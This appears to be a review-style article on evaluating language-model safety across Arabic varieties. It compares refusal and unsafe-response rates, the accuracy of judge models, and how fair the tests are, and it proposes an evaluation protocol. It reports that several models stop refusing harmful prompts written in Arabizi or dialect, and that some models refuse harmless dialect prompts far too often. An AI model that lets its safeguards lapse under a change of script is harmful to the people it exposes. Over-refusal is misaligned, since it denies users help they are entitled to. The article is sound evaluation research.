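Zbib and colleagues measured refusal directly. They used 730 prompts, of which 210 were harmful, 270 were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects, and 250 were plainly harmless. Each prompt had an MSA version and four automatic rewrites: Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and "noisy" Arabic with deliberate errors. The table gives the benign refusal rate B, followed by the harmful-prompt refusal rate H, both in per cent:

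| Model | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Noisy | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8 / 94.8 | 31.3 / 95.2 | 17.1 / 94.8 | 33.8 / 91.9 | 45.0 / 70.0 |
| Fanar 9B | 5.8 / 93.3 | 7.7 / 88.1 | 5.2 / 88.1 | 8.7 / 86.2 | 3.3 / 43.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 / 94.3 | 24.8 / 86.7 | 22.1 / 88.6 | 30.8 / 89.0 | 49.6 / 83.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 8.3 / 71.4 | 5.8 / 78.1 | 14.0 / 78.6 | 14.6 / 22.9 |
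| Qwen 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 7.5 / 73.8 | 5.6 / 77.1 | 9.8 / 72.9 | 8.3 / 30.0 |

In Arabizi, the two Qwen models and Fanar stop refusing most harmful prompts. ALLaM and Llama still refuse most of them, but they also refuse nearly half of the harmless ones. ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful prompts (H) drops by about 25 points as well.

H minus B measures how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, since a model that refused at random would score zero. The difference is 78 to 88 points in MSA, but in Arabizi it falls to 41 for Fanar, 34 for Llama, 25 for ALLaM, 22 for Qwen 7B and 8 for Qwen 3B, so all five models lose much of their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The models may differ mainly in how they respond to messages they can't understand. Qwen and Fanar tend to answer anyway, while ALLaM and Llama tend to refuse, much as the medical models called romanized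 messages too vague.

Zbib and colleagues' average refusal rates set a minimum for flip rates, which they don't report. Qwen 3B refuses 86.2% of harmful prompts in MSA and 22.9% in Arabizi, so its decision must differ on at least 63% of the pairs. For harmless prompts, the minimum is 34% for both ALLaM and Llama.

The researchers' hand-checked sample contained only ten Arabizi responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, too few to estimate how often the models gave harmful answers in Arabizi.

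Changes in Egyptian and Levantine are smaller. H falls by 5 to 15 points in four models and doesn't fall in ALLaM. B rises by less than 10 points except in Egyptian for ALLaM, which refuses 31.3% of harmless prompts in that dialect, nearly three times its rate in MSA. If the later ALLaM 2 is also too cautious in Egyptian, that could explain part of its lower unsafe-response rate in the dialect on SalamahBench, which has no harmless prompts and so can't measure excessive refusal.

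Noisy Arabic raises B and lowers H in every model. ALLaM's B triples to 33.8%, so in this test a user who types carelessly in MSA is about as likely to be refused unnecessarily as one who writes in Egyptian Arabic.

### Does safety training in MSA carry over?

Zbib and colleagues also tested whether more safety training in MSA would help with Arabizi. They trained each model on harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The refusals made up 20% of the examples for Fanar and 5% for the other models, and the harmful requests were MSA translations of English ones. On a separate test set, mostly in MSA, this raised H from 70–86% to 90–93%. The table shows what happened in Arabizi:

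| Model | B before | B after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 45.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Fanar 9B | 3.3% | 2.5% | 43.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 57.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 14.6% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3% | 11.2% | 30.0% | 43.3% |

H rose in all five models, but none reached 90%, and three stayed below 55%. The increases for ALLaM and Llama, 4.8 points each, are small compared with their margins of error. Llama's B rose even more than its H, so the training made it refuse more Arabizi prompts of both kinds without making it better at choosing which to refuse. Fanar improved most clearly, since it refused more harmful prompts and slightly fewer harmless ones.

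The experiment can't establish whether the remaining failures come from having safety examples only in MSA, because no model received the same examples in Arabizi for comparison. The Nile-Chat results suggest another explanation, that models of this size often can't read Arabizi, and no number of MSA refusals would teach them to. The first explanation calls for safety examples in Arabizi, and the second for more ordinary Arabizi text.

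The comparison between forms is also incomplete because the paper gives results after training for Arabizi but not for the Egyptian, Levantine and noisy versions. It therefore can't show whether the training carried over better to dialects in Arabic script than to Arabizi. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi prompts, and the paper doesn't specify whether they are in MSA or a dialect, so the change of script may include a change of variety. The judge model was also less accurate on Arabizi, and some of the rewrites were unnatural.

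A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on safety examples in MSA, a second on the same examples in Arabizi, and a third on an equal amount of harmless Arabizi text. If the harmless text alone raised H, poor comprehension would be the likelier cause. If only the Arabizi safety examples raised H, the model could probably already read the requests but had not learned to refuse them in Arabizi. Nile-Chat would also be useful to test, because its developers used Latin-letter text in every stage of its training, including the stage that adjusts refusals. Shang and colleagues tested its comprehension, translation and ability to follow instructions, but not how often it refuses in each script.

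## Errors in measuring safety across varieties

When a model appears less safe in Arabizi than in MSA, part of the difference may come from the test. The judge model may mislabel responses, a rewritten prompt may not mean what the original meant, and an evaluator may treat every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. Such errors can create a gap or hide a real one if they are more common in one variety than in another. If they are equally common in every variety, they can distort the size of a gap but won't create one.

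### How accurate the judges are

Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 1,440 responses from the three Arabic-centred models in SalamahBench, with a third settling disagreements. The experts found 610 of the responses unsafe. The table compares the judges with these labels, then gives the unsafe-response rate that each judge produces for each model on the full benchmark:

| Judge | Labels correct | Unsafe responses caught | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
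|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

Karnak 1 is by far the least safe model according to Qwen3Guard and the safest according to PolyGuard. PolyGuard scored 59.0%, barely above the 57.6% that a judge would score by calling every response safe. The majority vote does worse than Qwen3Guard alone because the two weaker judges can outvote it. Abdelnasser and colleagues consider ALLaM 2's lead robust but say that the order of Fanar 2 and Karnak 1 depends on the judge. However, PolyGuard is the only judge that doesn't rank ALLaM 2 first and Fanar 2 above Karnak 1, and it misses so many unsafe responses that its ranking is weak evidence.

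Qwen3Guard's accuracy is close to the 85.8% agreement between the two experts before the third joined. But its 89.0% catch rate is probably too high. To include enough unsafe responses, the researchers drew about half of the sample from responses that at least one judge had flagged. Among the 744 sample responses that Qwen3Guard passed as safe, the experts found 67 unsafe, or 9%. On the full benchmark, the judge passes 89% of the three models' responses. If 9% of those were also unsafe, it would miss about 8 unsafe answers per 100 responses and catch about 9, or only around half. This estimate is rough because the sample gives every category of harm equal weight, but it suggests that the true unsafe-response rates are higher than the published ones.

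False alarms vary by category. In the sample, 57 of Qwen3Guard's 60 flags for intellectual property were correct, compared with 29 of 60 for child sexual exploitation. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for most of ALLaM 2's sharp rise in unsafe answers about intellectual property in Moroccan.

The choice of judge also changes the measured gap between varieties. For Qwen 3.8, the general multilingual model in SalamahBench, the unsafe-response rate changes as follows between MSA and Moroccan:

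| Judge | MSA | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| PolyGuard | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Majority vote | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Depending on the judge, an evaluator could report from the same responses that Moroccan Arabic multiplies the unsafe-response rate by ten or cuts it in half. Labels from the two better judges show increases in all five dialects, so an increase is fairly well supported, but its size is not. The experts' sample contained no responses from Qwen 3.8, so it doesn't show how accurately any judge labels that model's responses.

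Models can rank differently under the same judge, depending on whether responses that Qwen3Guard labels controversial count as unsafe. Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R, which the researchers tested only in MSA, both have an unsafe-response rate of 5.6% when controversial responses are included, but rates of 2.9% and 4.1%, respectively, when they are not.

Other judges have similar weaknesses. FanarGuard, a safety classifier for Arabic, labelled 84% of a 120-response sample correctly, almost the same share as Qwen3Guard on the larger set, but caught only 7 of the 24 unsafe responses. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 801 human-written MSA prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and trained annotators rated the responses. Most models answered about half of the prompts unsafely. GPT-4o, used as the judge instead, was right about 50%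 of the time, which is about as accurate as labelling every response safe, and caught about 22% of the unsafe responses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge better, but these responses were in MSA, which should be the easiest variety for a judge.

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2. A human annotator relabelled 242 of the responses and agreed with it on 77.7%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most responses are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

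κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.44 implies chance agreement of about 60% ((0.777 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.44). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so 0.44 is moderate. The judge's errors were mostly unsafe responses it passed as safe, which matters a great deal when the measured rates are so low. GPT-5.2 flagged 60 of the seven models' 3,500 responses as unsafe. If only 2% of the remaining 3,440 were also unsafe, the true total would be more than double.

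Human labels have limits too, because people disagree about what is harmful. Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, judged responses on politically sensitive topics from two perspectives, a government's and its opposition's. When the model Jais denied that the Lebanese government tolerates corruption, its answer counted as safe from the government's perspective and unsafe from the opposition's. When it listed examples of corruption, the labels were reversed. Improving the judge's Arabic would not settle such cases. To assemble training data on offensive language, the *Jais 2* developers had a model assess each sentence alongside its existing label, and discarded the examples where the model disagreed with the label. This makes the data more consistent, but it may also remove the hard cases.

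### When a judge reads one variety better than another

Zbib and colleagues checked how well their judge, a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, recognized refusals in each form of Arabic. Two annotators labelled 300 responses without knowing the judge's labels. The judge was right on 90% of the responses to MSA and Egyptian prompts, 95% for Levantine and 87.5% for noisy Arabic, but only 77.5% for Arabizi.

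The paper doesn't give the number of responses per form. The percentages fit 100 responses from the main MSA test and 40 from each of the other groups, which would give exactly the overall accuracy of 88.7%. If so, the judge made 9 errors on 40 Arabizi responses, and its true accuracy on Arabizi could be from about 63% to 88%. The annotators agreed on 75% of the Arabizi responses, compared with 89% overall, so some of the apparent errors may be responses that are hard for anyone to classify. A second judge, Aya Expanse 32B, classified 87.5% of the Arabizi responses correctly.

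Unequal accuracy can create a gap where none exists. Let U be the true unsafe-response rate, r the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

U × r + (1 − U) × f.

Suppose a model replies to MSA prompts in MSA and to dialect prompts in dialect, and the judge reads dialect less well:

| Case | True rate U | Caught r | Wrongly flagged f | Measured rate |
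|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Dialect, equally safe | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Dialect, less safe | 15% | 60% | 2% | 10.7% |

In the second row, the dialect appears 3 points safer than MSA although the model behaves identically in both. That error is large compared with the mean Dialect Shifts in SalamahBench, which range from −0.8 to +3.9 points for the Arabic-centred models. In the third row, the dialect is actually 5 points less safe, but almost none of that difference appears in the measurement.

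For very safe models, a judge's false alarms matter more than the unsafe answers it misses. For example, a model might answer 1% of harmful prompts unsafely in both MSA and dialect, with the judge catching 90% of those answers. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in MSA and 4% in dialect, the measured rates of unsafe answers are 2.9% and 4.9%. The model then appears much less safe in dialect, but the entire difference comes from safe responses that were wrongly flagged.

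SalamahBench largely avoids this problem for its three Arabic-centred models because they nearly always replied in MSA. The risk grows as models get better at replying in dialect, and Abdelnasser and colleagues note that nobody has studied how well Qwen3Guard works on such replies.

The Arabizi results are more vulnerable to judge error, but it can't explain the largest changes. If half of the 40 audited Arabizi responses were to harmful prompts, and all nine errors were refusals that the judge missed, it would have missed 9 of 20. That could lower the measured refusal rate by 45 points at most. Between MSA and Arabizi, the rate fell by 50 to 63 points for Fanar and the two Qwen models. A sample of 40 is too small to set a strict limit, but these models very probably refuse far fewer harmful requests in Arabizi. Judge error alone could produce the falls of 25 points for ALLaM and 10 points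 for Llama, although nearly all the errors would have to be missed refusals.

The judge also made the models look better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. According to its labels on a balanced part of the audit, the models refused 16.7% of harmless prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones, a difference of 65 points. The human labels put these rates at 23.3% and 76.7%, a difference of 53 points.

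### Errors in the rewritten prompts

Zbib and colleagues also had two annotators check 30 automatic rewrites in each form other than MSA. The annotators rated 27 of the 30 as natural or mostly natural in Egyptian and 27 in Levantine, but only 22 in Arabizi and 22 in noisy Arabic. One Egyptian rewrite and two in each of the other forms were invalid or had changed in meaning. The rest were understandable but unnatural.

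Two of the 30 sampled Arabizi rewrites were bad, which is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 2% to 21%. A model should respond differently to a prompt whose meaning has changed, so bad rewrites could explain small gaps in refusal rates. But Levantine had as many bad rewrites as Arabizi, and the models' refusal rates changed far less in Levantine, so bad rewrites are unlikely to be the main reason for the large drop in Arabizi.

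The effect of unnatural wording is harder to assess. Arabizi from GPT-4o-mini could be more difficult for a model than the Arabizi people type, because nobody writes that way. It could also be easier if the spelling is more regular. The audit can't show which effect is larger.

The translation model may also refuse to translate harmful prompts, as it did at first for 157 of the SalamahBench prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues recovered nearly all of these, but note that an earlier Arabic dataset, PGPrompts, lost part of its material because its translation model refused some of the English prompts.

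The effect of such losses depends on what an evaluator removes. Removing every version of a refused prompt keeps the comparison between varieties fair but makes the whole test milder. If only the refused dialect version is removed, the MSA set keeps more of the most harmful prompts, so the dialect can appear safer than it is. The 157 lost prompts are a small share of the 8,270 total, but Qwen 3.8 gave only about 116 unsafe answers in MSA, so losing even a few dozen prompts that tend to produce unsafe answers would noticeably change its unsafe rate.

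SalamahBench used another model, Gemma 4 31B, to detect the refusals. In a test where the researchers had replaced about half of the translations with refusal messages, it was right 99.9% of the time. Outright refusals are easy to detect, but a translation that softens the request is harder to catch and would also make the dialect look safer. The native-speaker check of 120 Egyptian translations found almost no softening. For the other four dialects, the evidence is a trial in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored translations of 100 MSA passages into each dialect. It gave them an average of 99 out of 100, but it belongs to the same model family as the translator and may miss the same kinds of errors.

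### Misreading refusals and other responses

Even when a judge identifies refusals correctly, an evaluator can misinterpret the results. In the audit by Zbib and colleagues, treating all 44 ineffective refusals as harmful would exaggerate the danger, since only 25 clearly were and 10 were confused answers or safe redirections. The other nine were mixed or leaky refusals, which may have given away some harmful content. The audit's harmful-prompt refusal rate apparently counts these nine as refusals, so it could understate the danger. The reported percentages fit a set of 150 harmful prompts with 115 apparent refusals and 35 other responses, and the 44 ineffective refusals equal those 35 plus the nine.

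The two errors nearly cancel in this sample, where 23.3% of responses didn't look like refusals and 22.7% were harmful, mixed or leaky. They may not cancel in other varieties. For example, a model that reads Arabizi poorly may give more confused answers, and its low refusal rate would then overstate the harm. The audit includes too few such responses in Arabizi to tell whether this happens.

The ASAS results show that counting refusals can greatly underestimate safety. Abed and colleagues rated 68% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses as safe and divided these into helpful answers, justified refusals and refusals with no clear safety reason. Refusals with no clear safety reason made up 2.6% of Claude's safe responses and 6.5% of its refusals, so refusals must account for about 40% of the safe responses, or 27% of all responses. The other 73% were not refusals, but only 32% of all responses were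 unsafe. An evaluator who counted every non-refusal as unsafe would therefore have reported more than twice the rate of unsafe responses.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model detected a danger. In ASAS, 18.5% of Fanar's refusals had no clear safety reason. If a model refuses more often in a dialect because it can't interpret the request, its refusal rate on harmful prompts rises even though it is no better at detecting harm.

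SalamahBench's published refusal counts, such as 39,694 refusals out of 49,620 responses for ALLaM 2, are likely to be too high, because Qwen3Guard probably counts many safe answers and redirections as refusals. It correctly judged whether a response was a refusal in 72.6% of the 1,440 responses that experts checked. The experts' agreement statistics imply that they counted only about 17% of those responses as refusals, so a judge that never reported a refusal would have been right about 83% of the time.

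Papers sometimes exaggerate results when they cite one another. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in languages with little training text. They placed Arabic among the languages with plenty of text, where the attacks rarely worked. Ashraf and colleagues nevertheless cite the 79% figure for "lower-resource languages like Arabic", and Abed and colleagues present it as the share of harmful Arabic content that models fail to detect.

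## What a fair safety evaluation would require

Better judges and cleaner translations would make a test more accurate, but evaluators also have to decide what counts as treating varieties of Arabic fairly. Fairness involves three separate demands:

1. Equal protection: a harmful request should be no more likely to get a harmful answer in one variety than in another.
2. Equal access to help: the model should refuse harmless requests equally rarely in every variety, and its answers should be equally useful.
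3. Equally accurate measurement: the judge should catch the same share of unsafe responses in every variety and wrongly flag the same share of safe ones.

A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. In the tests by Zbib and colleagues, ALLaM 7B refused about 95% of harmful prompts in both MSA and Egyptian, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Egyptian as in MSA. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks, describes a similar result for Claude, which gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic than in English on the LinguaSafe benchmark but was more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. An evaluator who counted only harmful answers would have concluded that Claude served Arabic speakers better.

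Some safety filters block any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks contain unusual text. In a 2025 study that Mustafa and Wu cite, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. Language models might well assign similarly low probabilities to Arabizi, which would lead these filters to block it too.

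The tools used to measure safety can also be much less accurate in one language than in another. WildGuard, a program that flags harmful text, had an F1 score of 79% on Singlish and 2% on Tamil in a test built for Singapore, where people use both on the same platforms. An evaluator who relied on WildGuard would probably miss nearly all the harm in Tamil. If a platform used it to block harmful messages, Tamil speakers would be less protected.

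Equal rates aren't enough, because a developer could achieve them by making the model worse in MSA. An evaluation also needs a limit that every variety has to meet, so the result for the worst variety matters more than the average.

Few existing tests could check all this. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review, 18 don't account for dialect or mixed language, and only five systematically measure mistakes on harmless text. The figure of 18 is approximate, because the two reviewers often disagreed about dialect coverage before they tightened their definitions. The review doesn't include SalamahBench or ArabicDialectSafety.

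### Rewritten or native prompts

The main design choice is whether to rewrite the same MSA prompts in every dialect, as in SalamahBench, or to collect separate prompts from native speakers, as in ArabicDialectSafety.

Rewriting each prompt in every dialect keeps the request constant and gives every dialect prompts in every category of harm. ArabicDialectSafety contains 3,775 harmful prompts about adult content in Modern Standard Arabic but none in Moroccan, Algerian or Palestinian Arabic, so it can't be used to test how models handle such requests in those dialects.

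People write harmful requests directly in their dialect rather than translating them from MSA. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, found that models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese. Native writers also think of topics that translated tests lack. BengaliMoralBench, written by 30 Bengali speakers, includes questions about the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity.

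The effect of cultural content is harder to establish. On FLAMES, a Chinese test built around local values such as harmony, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese tests. The FLAMES prompts were also trickier, which accounts for an unknown share of the gap.

Prompts written by native speakers are slow and expensive to produce, and they have biases of their own. For ArabicDialectSafety, Zaghouani and colleagues organized four regional teams, who wrote prompts for six weeks. About 11% of the prompts needed discussion or a ruling because the annotators disagreed. AraSafe, an earlier Arabic dataset, has prompts from 110 people in eight countries, about two-thirds of them from Egypt. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt the prompts in RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages.

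These costs are a reason to have a model write the dialect, but Zaghouani, in guidelines for people who build dialect resources, warns that this can erase the variation such resources exist to record. Models have seen more of the prestigious varieties, so their output tends towards those forms and uses one spelling where people use several. If developers then train new models on that output, rare forms become rarer still. The guidelines contain no experiments, but the Sa'idi study provides some supporting evidence. Four of its five models usually preferred a Cairene form even in a Sa'idi sentence.

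Cantonese, like an Arabic dialect, is mainly spoken, has no standard spelling and exists alongside a more prestigious relative, Mandarin. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in which the Canadian team translated prompts into Cantonese by machine. The translations were often confused with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to edit them heavily.

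Checking translations one at a time won't reveal this kind of loss. Each of the 8,270 Egyptian prompts in SalamahBench could pass as good Egyptian even if they all used the same spelling of "now". Zaghouani recommends that native speakers list the words, endings and spellings that mark a dialect, and that developers compare how often these occur in human and machine text. One suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If people use three spellings of a word 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a model always uses the first, the divergence is about 0.24. The evaluator could ask the model for more variety or have people rewrite some of the prompts.

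A combined design would pair dialect and MSA prompts in both directions. For half of the pairs, native speakers would write the prompt in dialect, and a translator would produce the MSA version. For the other half, a machine would translate MSA prompts into dialect. A model that is less safe in dialect in both halves probably has a real weakness. If the gap appears only where a machine wrote the dialect, the translation is more likely the cause. Requests with no natural counterpart in another variety would form a third set, which the evaluator would report separately and not use to compare varieties.

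Models can still help with drafting if people correct the results. LinguaSafe combined machine translation, adaptation by a language model and human editing, which cut the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. But 12% is too high for a test meant to detect differences of a few percentage points.

### Who decides what is harmful

Even with a perfect pair of prompts, evaluators need a standard for judging the responses. The same standard can apply everywhere to requests for instructions on making a nerve agent, but not to many questions about politics and religion. For instance, Muslims disagree about whether it is acceptable to ask for help at a saint's shrine.

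Ashraf and colleagues tried to deal with political disagreement by judging responses from two sides. Their dataset has 2,726 questions about general risks, such as fraud and privacy, and 3,073 about sensitive matters in the Arab world. For regional topics that they considered uncontroversial, they used one set of criteria. For governance, human rights, the economy and disputed history, they used one set for a government's perspective and another for its opposition's. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, labelled harmful:

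| Model | General risks | Regional topics, government's view | Regional topics, opposition's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 54.9% | 33.5% |
| Jais | 17.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2 | 23.1% | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 | 32.5% | 77.5% | 53.1% |
| AceGPT | 35.3% | 62.7% | 40.0% |

Changing the perspective moves the rates for regional topics by 18 to 24 points. It has much less effect on the order of the models: GPT-4o has the lowest rate and Llama 3 the highest from both perspectives.

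All these rates are probably too high. The *Jais 2* developers checked a sample of responses by hand, found many false alarms, and so changed one of the judge's questions. The regional rates can also count political disagreement as harm. Under the opposition's criteria for governance, a response is harmful unless it confirms the claims of misrule and avoids incitement, so a neutral answer fails. When someone asked how the Lebanese government could fight corruption, Jais suggested strategies, and its answer counted as unsafe from the opposition's perspective even though it endangered nobody.

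Using both government and opposition perspectives is more transparent than applying a single standard without disclosing whose view it reflects. But Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that these two perspectives leave out religious and ethnic minorities, and that governments disagree with one another, as do opposition groups. One person drafted the regional questions, which are meant to cover 22 countries.

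Evaluators should keep contested topics out of the main safety score. They can still test these topics with paired prompts, because checking consistency doesn't require deciding who is right. If a model lists allegations of corruption when one user asks in Modern Standard Arabic and denies them when another asks in Egyptian Arabic, it misleads one of the two users whatever the truth is. Evaluators can compare which facts, claims and viewpoints each answer includes.

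Some harms depend on local law or custom, and the joint test by the safety institutes shows how easily evaluators can misjudge them. The Canadian team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether models respect the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Evaluators testing models in Arabic also have to state which country's law applies, because a prompt's dialect doesn't determine this.

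Local customs can create risks that a general list of hazards would miss. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), by the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, gives the example of a user who wants to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good answer would mention this. MLCommons asks regional partners to define what is appropriate in their own cultures.

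Other developers have made similar separations. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 types of harm specific to each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws, and tests cultural sensitivity separately. It also describes an earlier dataset, Aya Red-teaming, which labels every prompt "global" or "local". *FanarGuard* (2025) reports separate Arabic results for unsafe content, excessive refusal and cultural safety. Local law is a reasonable guide to copyright or consumer fraud, but a poor one where it punishes peaceful criticism of a ruler, because a model would then count as safe for helping to silence people.

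### How many pairs a test needs

A test with too few prompts will often miss a real difference. The chance of detecting a difference that exists is called the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Let ψ be the share of discordant pairs and δ the true difference between the two refusal rates. For McNemar's test with the usual threshold of 0.05, the approximate number of pairs is

n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

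The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose a model refuses only the MSA version of 4% of harmful pairs and only the dialect version of 2%. Then ψ is 0.06 and δ is 0.02, so the test needs about 1,175 pairs. About 70 of these would be discordant, typically split 47 to 23.

The answer depends heavily on both quantities:

| Discordant pairs | True difference | Pairs needed |
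|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 points | 1,175 |
| 6% | 4 points | 292 |
| 12% | 2 points | 2,353 |
| 12% | 4 points | 587 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Doubling the share of discordant pairs doubles that number, because flips in both directions add noise. In SalamahBench, between 8% and 17% of the Moroccan pairs got different verdicts, depending on the model, so 6% is somewhat optimistic. An evaluator should estimate ψ in a small trial first.

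Testing the same prompts in both varieties requires far fewer prompts than testing different ones in each. If a model refused 90% of harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and 88% in dialect, an evaluator using different prompts would need about 3,840 per variety to detect the difference.

Evaluators need many more pairs if they want a result for every type of harm. At 1,175 pairs per category, eleven categories would need about 12,900 pairs for every dialect. Running eleven tests also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the simplest correction, dividing the significance threshold by eleven, increases the total to about 22,300. SalamahBench has 4,767 prompts in its eleven named categories, with only about 110 in each of the smallest. For ALLaM 2, 17 of the 55 combinations of category and dialect had fewer than six discordant pairs, and Abdelnasser and colleagues rightly declined to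 interpret them.

Abdelnasser and colleagues' test was already expensive. Each model gives 49,620 responses, and three judges label each one, for a total of 148,860 judgments per model. The researchers therefore ran the full test on only four models and tested three others in MSA alone. Dropping the two weaker judges would cut the number of judgments by two-thirds with little loss.

With one judge, testing 12,900 prompts in six varieties of Arabic would take about 77,600 responses and as many judgments. People would also have to check nearly 65,000 dialect prompts, which might be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

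A smaller evaluation could look for small differences overall and only large ones within categories. With 292 prompts in each of eleven categories, an evaluator could detect a 4-point difference in any one category if 6% of pairs were discordant. That takes 3,212 prompts and 19,272 responses across six varieties. All the categories together would easily be enough to detect a 2-point difference. The evaluator can give more prompts to types of harm that matter more, such as weapons.

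Finding no significant difference doesn't establish equal treatment, especially in a small test. Evaluators should say in advance how large a gap they would accept, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. With 1,175 pairs, 6% of them discordant and split equally between the two directions, the interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4 points. This would support a claim that the refusal rates differ by less than 2 points, but not by less than 1.

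### A protocol

An evaluation that meets the three demands could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the varieties from usage data. Developers can estimate from their logs how many people write in each dialect and script, and publish only the totals. These shares should help decide how many prompts each variety gets, but small groups should stay in the test. It should include at least one less prestigious sub-dialect, such as Sa'idi, and Arabizi from several countries, since spelling habits differ.

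2. Write the pairs in both directions, and have speakers of each variety approve the wording and the meaning. Any text that a model wrote should carry a label, as Zaghouani recommends, so that later users can separate it from human writing.

3. Give every harmful prompt a harmless twin on the same subject, with some of the same alarming words. The dataset by Ashraf and colleagues has 1,923 such questions: 1,024 about regional topics, which they wrote by hand, and 899 about general risks, which they adapted from a Chinese dataset. The SalamahBench team left these out when it reused the dataset. Translating them into the dialects would be a cheap way to start measuring benign refusals.

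4. Send each version more than once, to measure how many flips occur by chance. The test should cover the whole product, including any filters around the model, because a filter may block a dialect that the model itself handles well.

5. Validate the judge in every variety. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that asks whether people evaluated at least some of the data in each language, and whether the researchers documented the annotators' language skills and allowed for disagreement. The sample must contain enough unsafe responses. If a judge catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

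6. Correct the measured rates for the judge's errors. If the judge catches a share r of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the true unsafe-response rate is (measured rate − f) / (r − f). In the earlier example of a dialect with a measured rate of 7.8%, r was 60% and f was 2%, so the formula gives the true rate of 10%. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in r and f as well.

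7. Report B, H and the unsafe-response rate for every variety, with confidence intervals and flip rates, and name the worst variety on each measure.

8. Repeat the test after every update to the model, its instructions or its filters. Some prompts should remain private, so that developers can't train on them. If the judge changes too, it should also relabel the old responses, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the model.

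An evaluator needs to be careful when naming the worst variety, because the highest of several measured rates of unsafe answers is usually too high. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful prompts unsafely in each of six varieties, and the evaluator tests 500 different prompts in each. The highest measured rate will average about 6.2% by chance. Using the same prompts in every variety reduces this effect, because a prompt that is hard in one variety tends to be hard in the others. The evaluator can also retest the apparent worst variety with new prompts before reporting the result.

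The protocol has much in common with the six principles Mustafa and Wu propose, which include native writing, separate results for each language and testing under realistic conditions. Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that better benchmarks lead to safer products.

### Official tests

The joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe is the closest official counterpart. Safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, none of which was Arabic. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

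Its greatest strength is that people assessed responses in every language, and their labels overrode the judge model's. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, but for privacy, English was about 8 points behind the best other language in one model and 14 in the other. An evaluator who assumed English is always the safest would have missed this.

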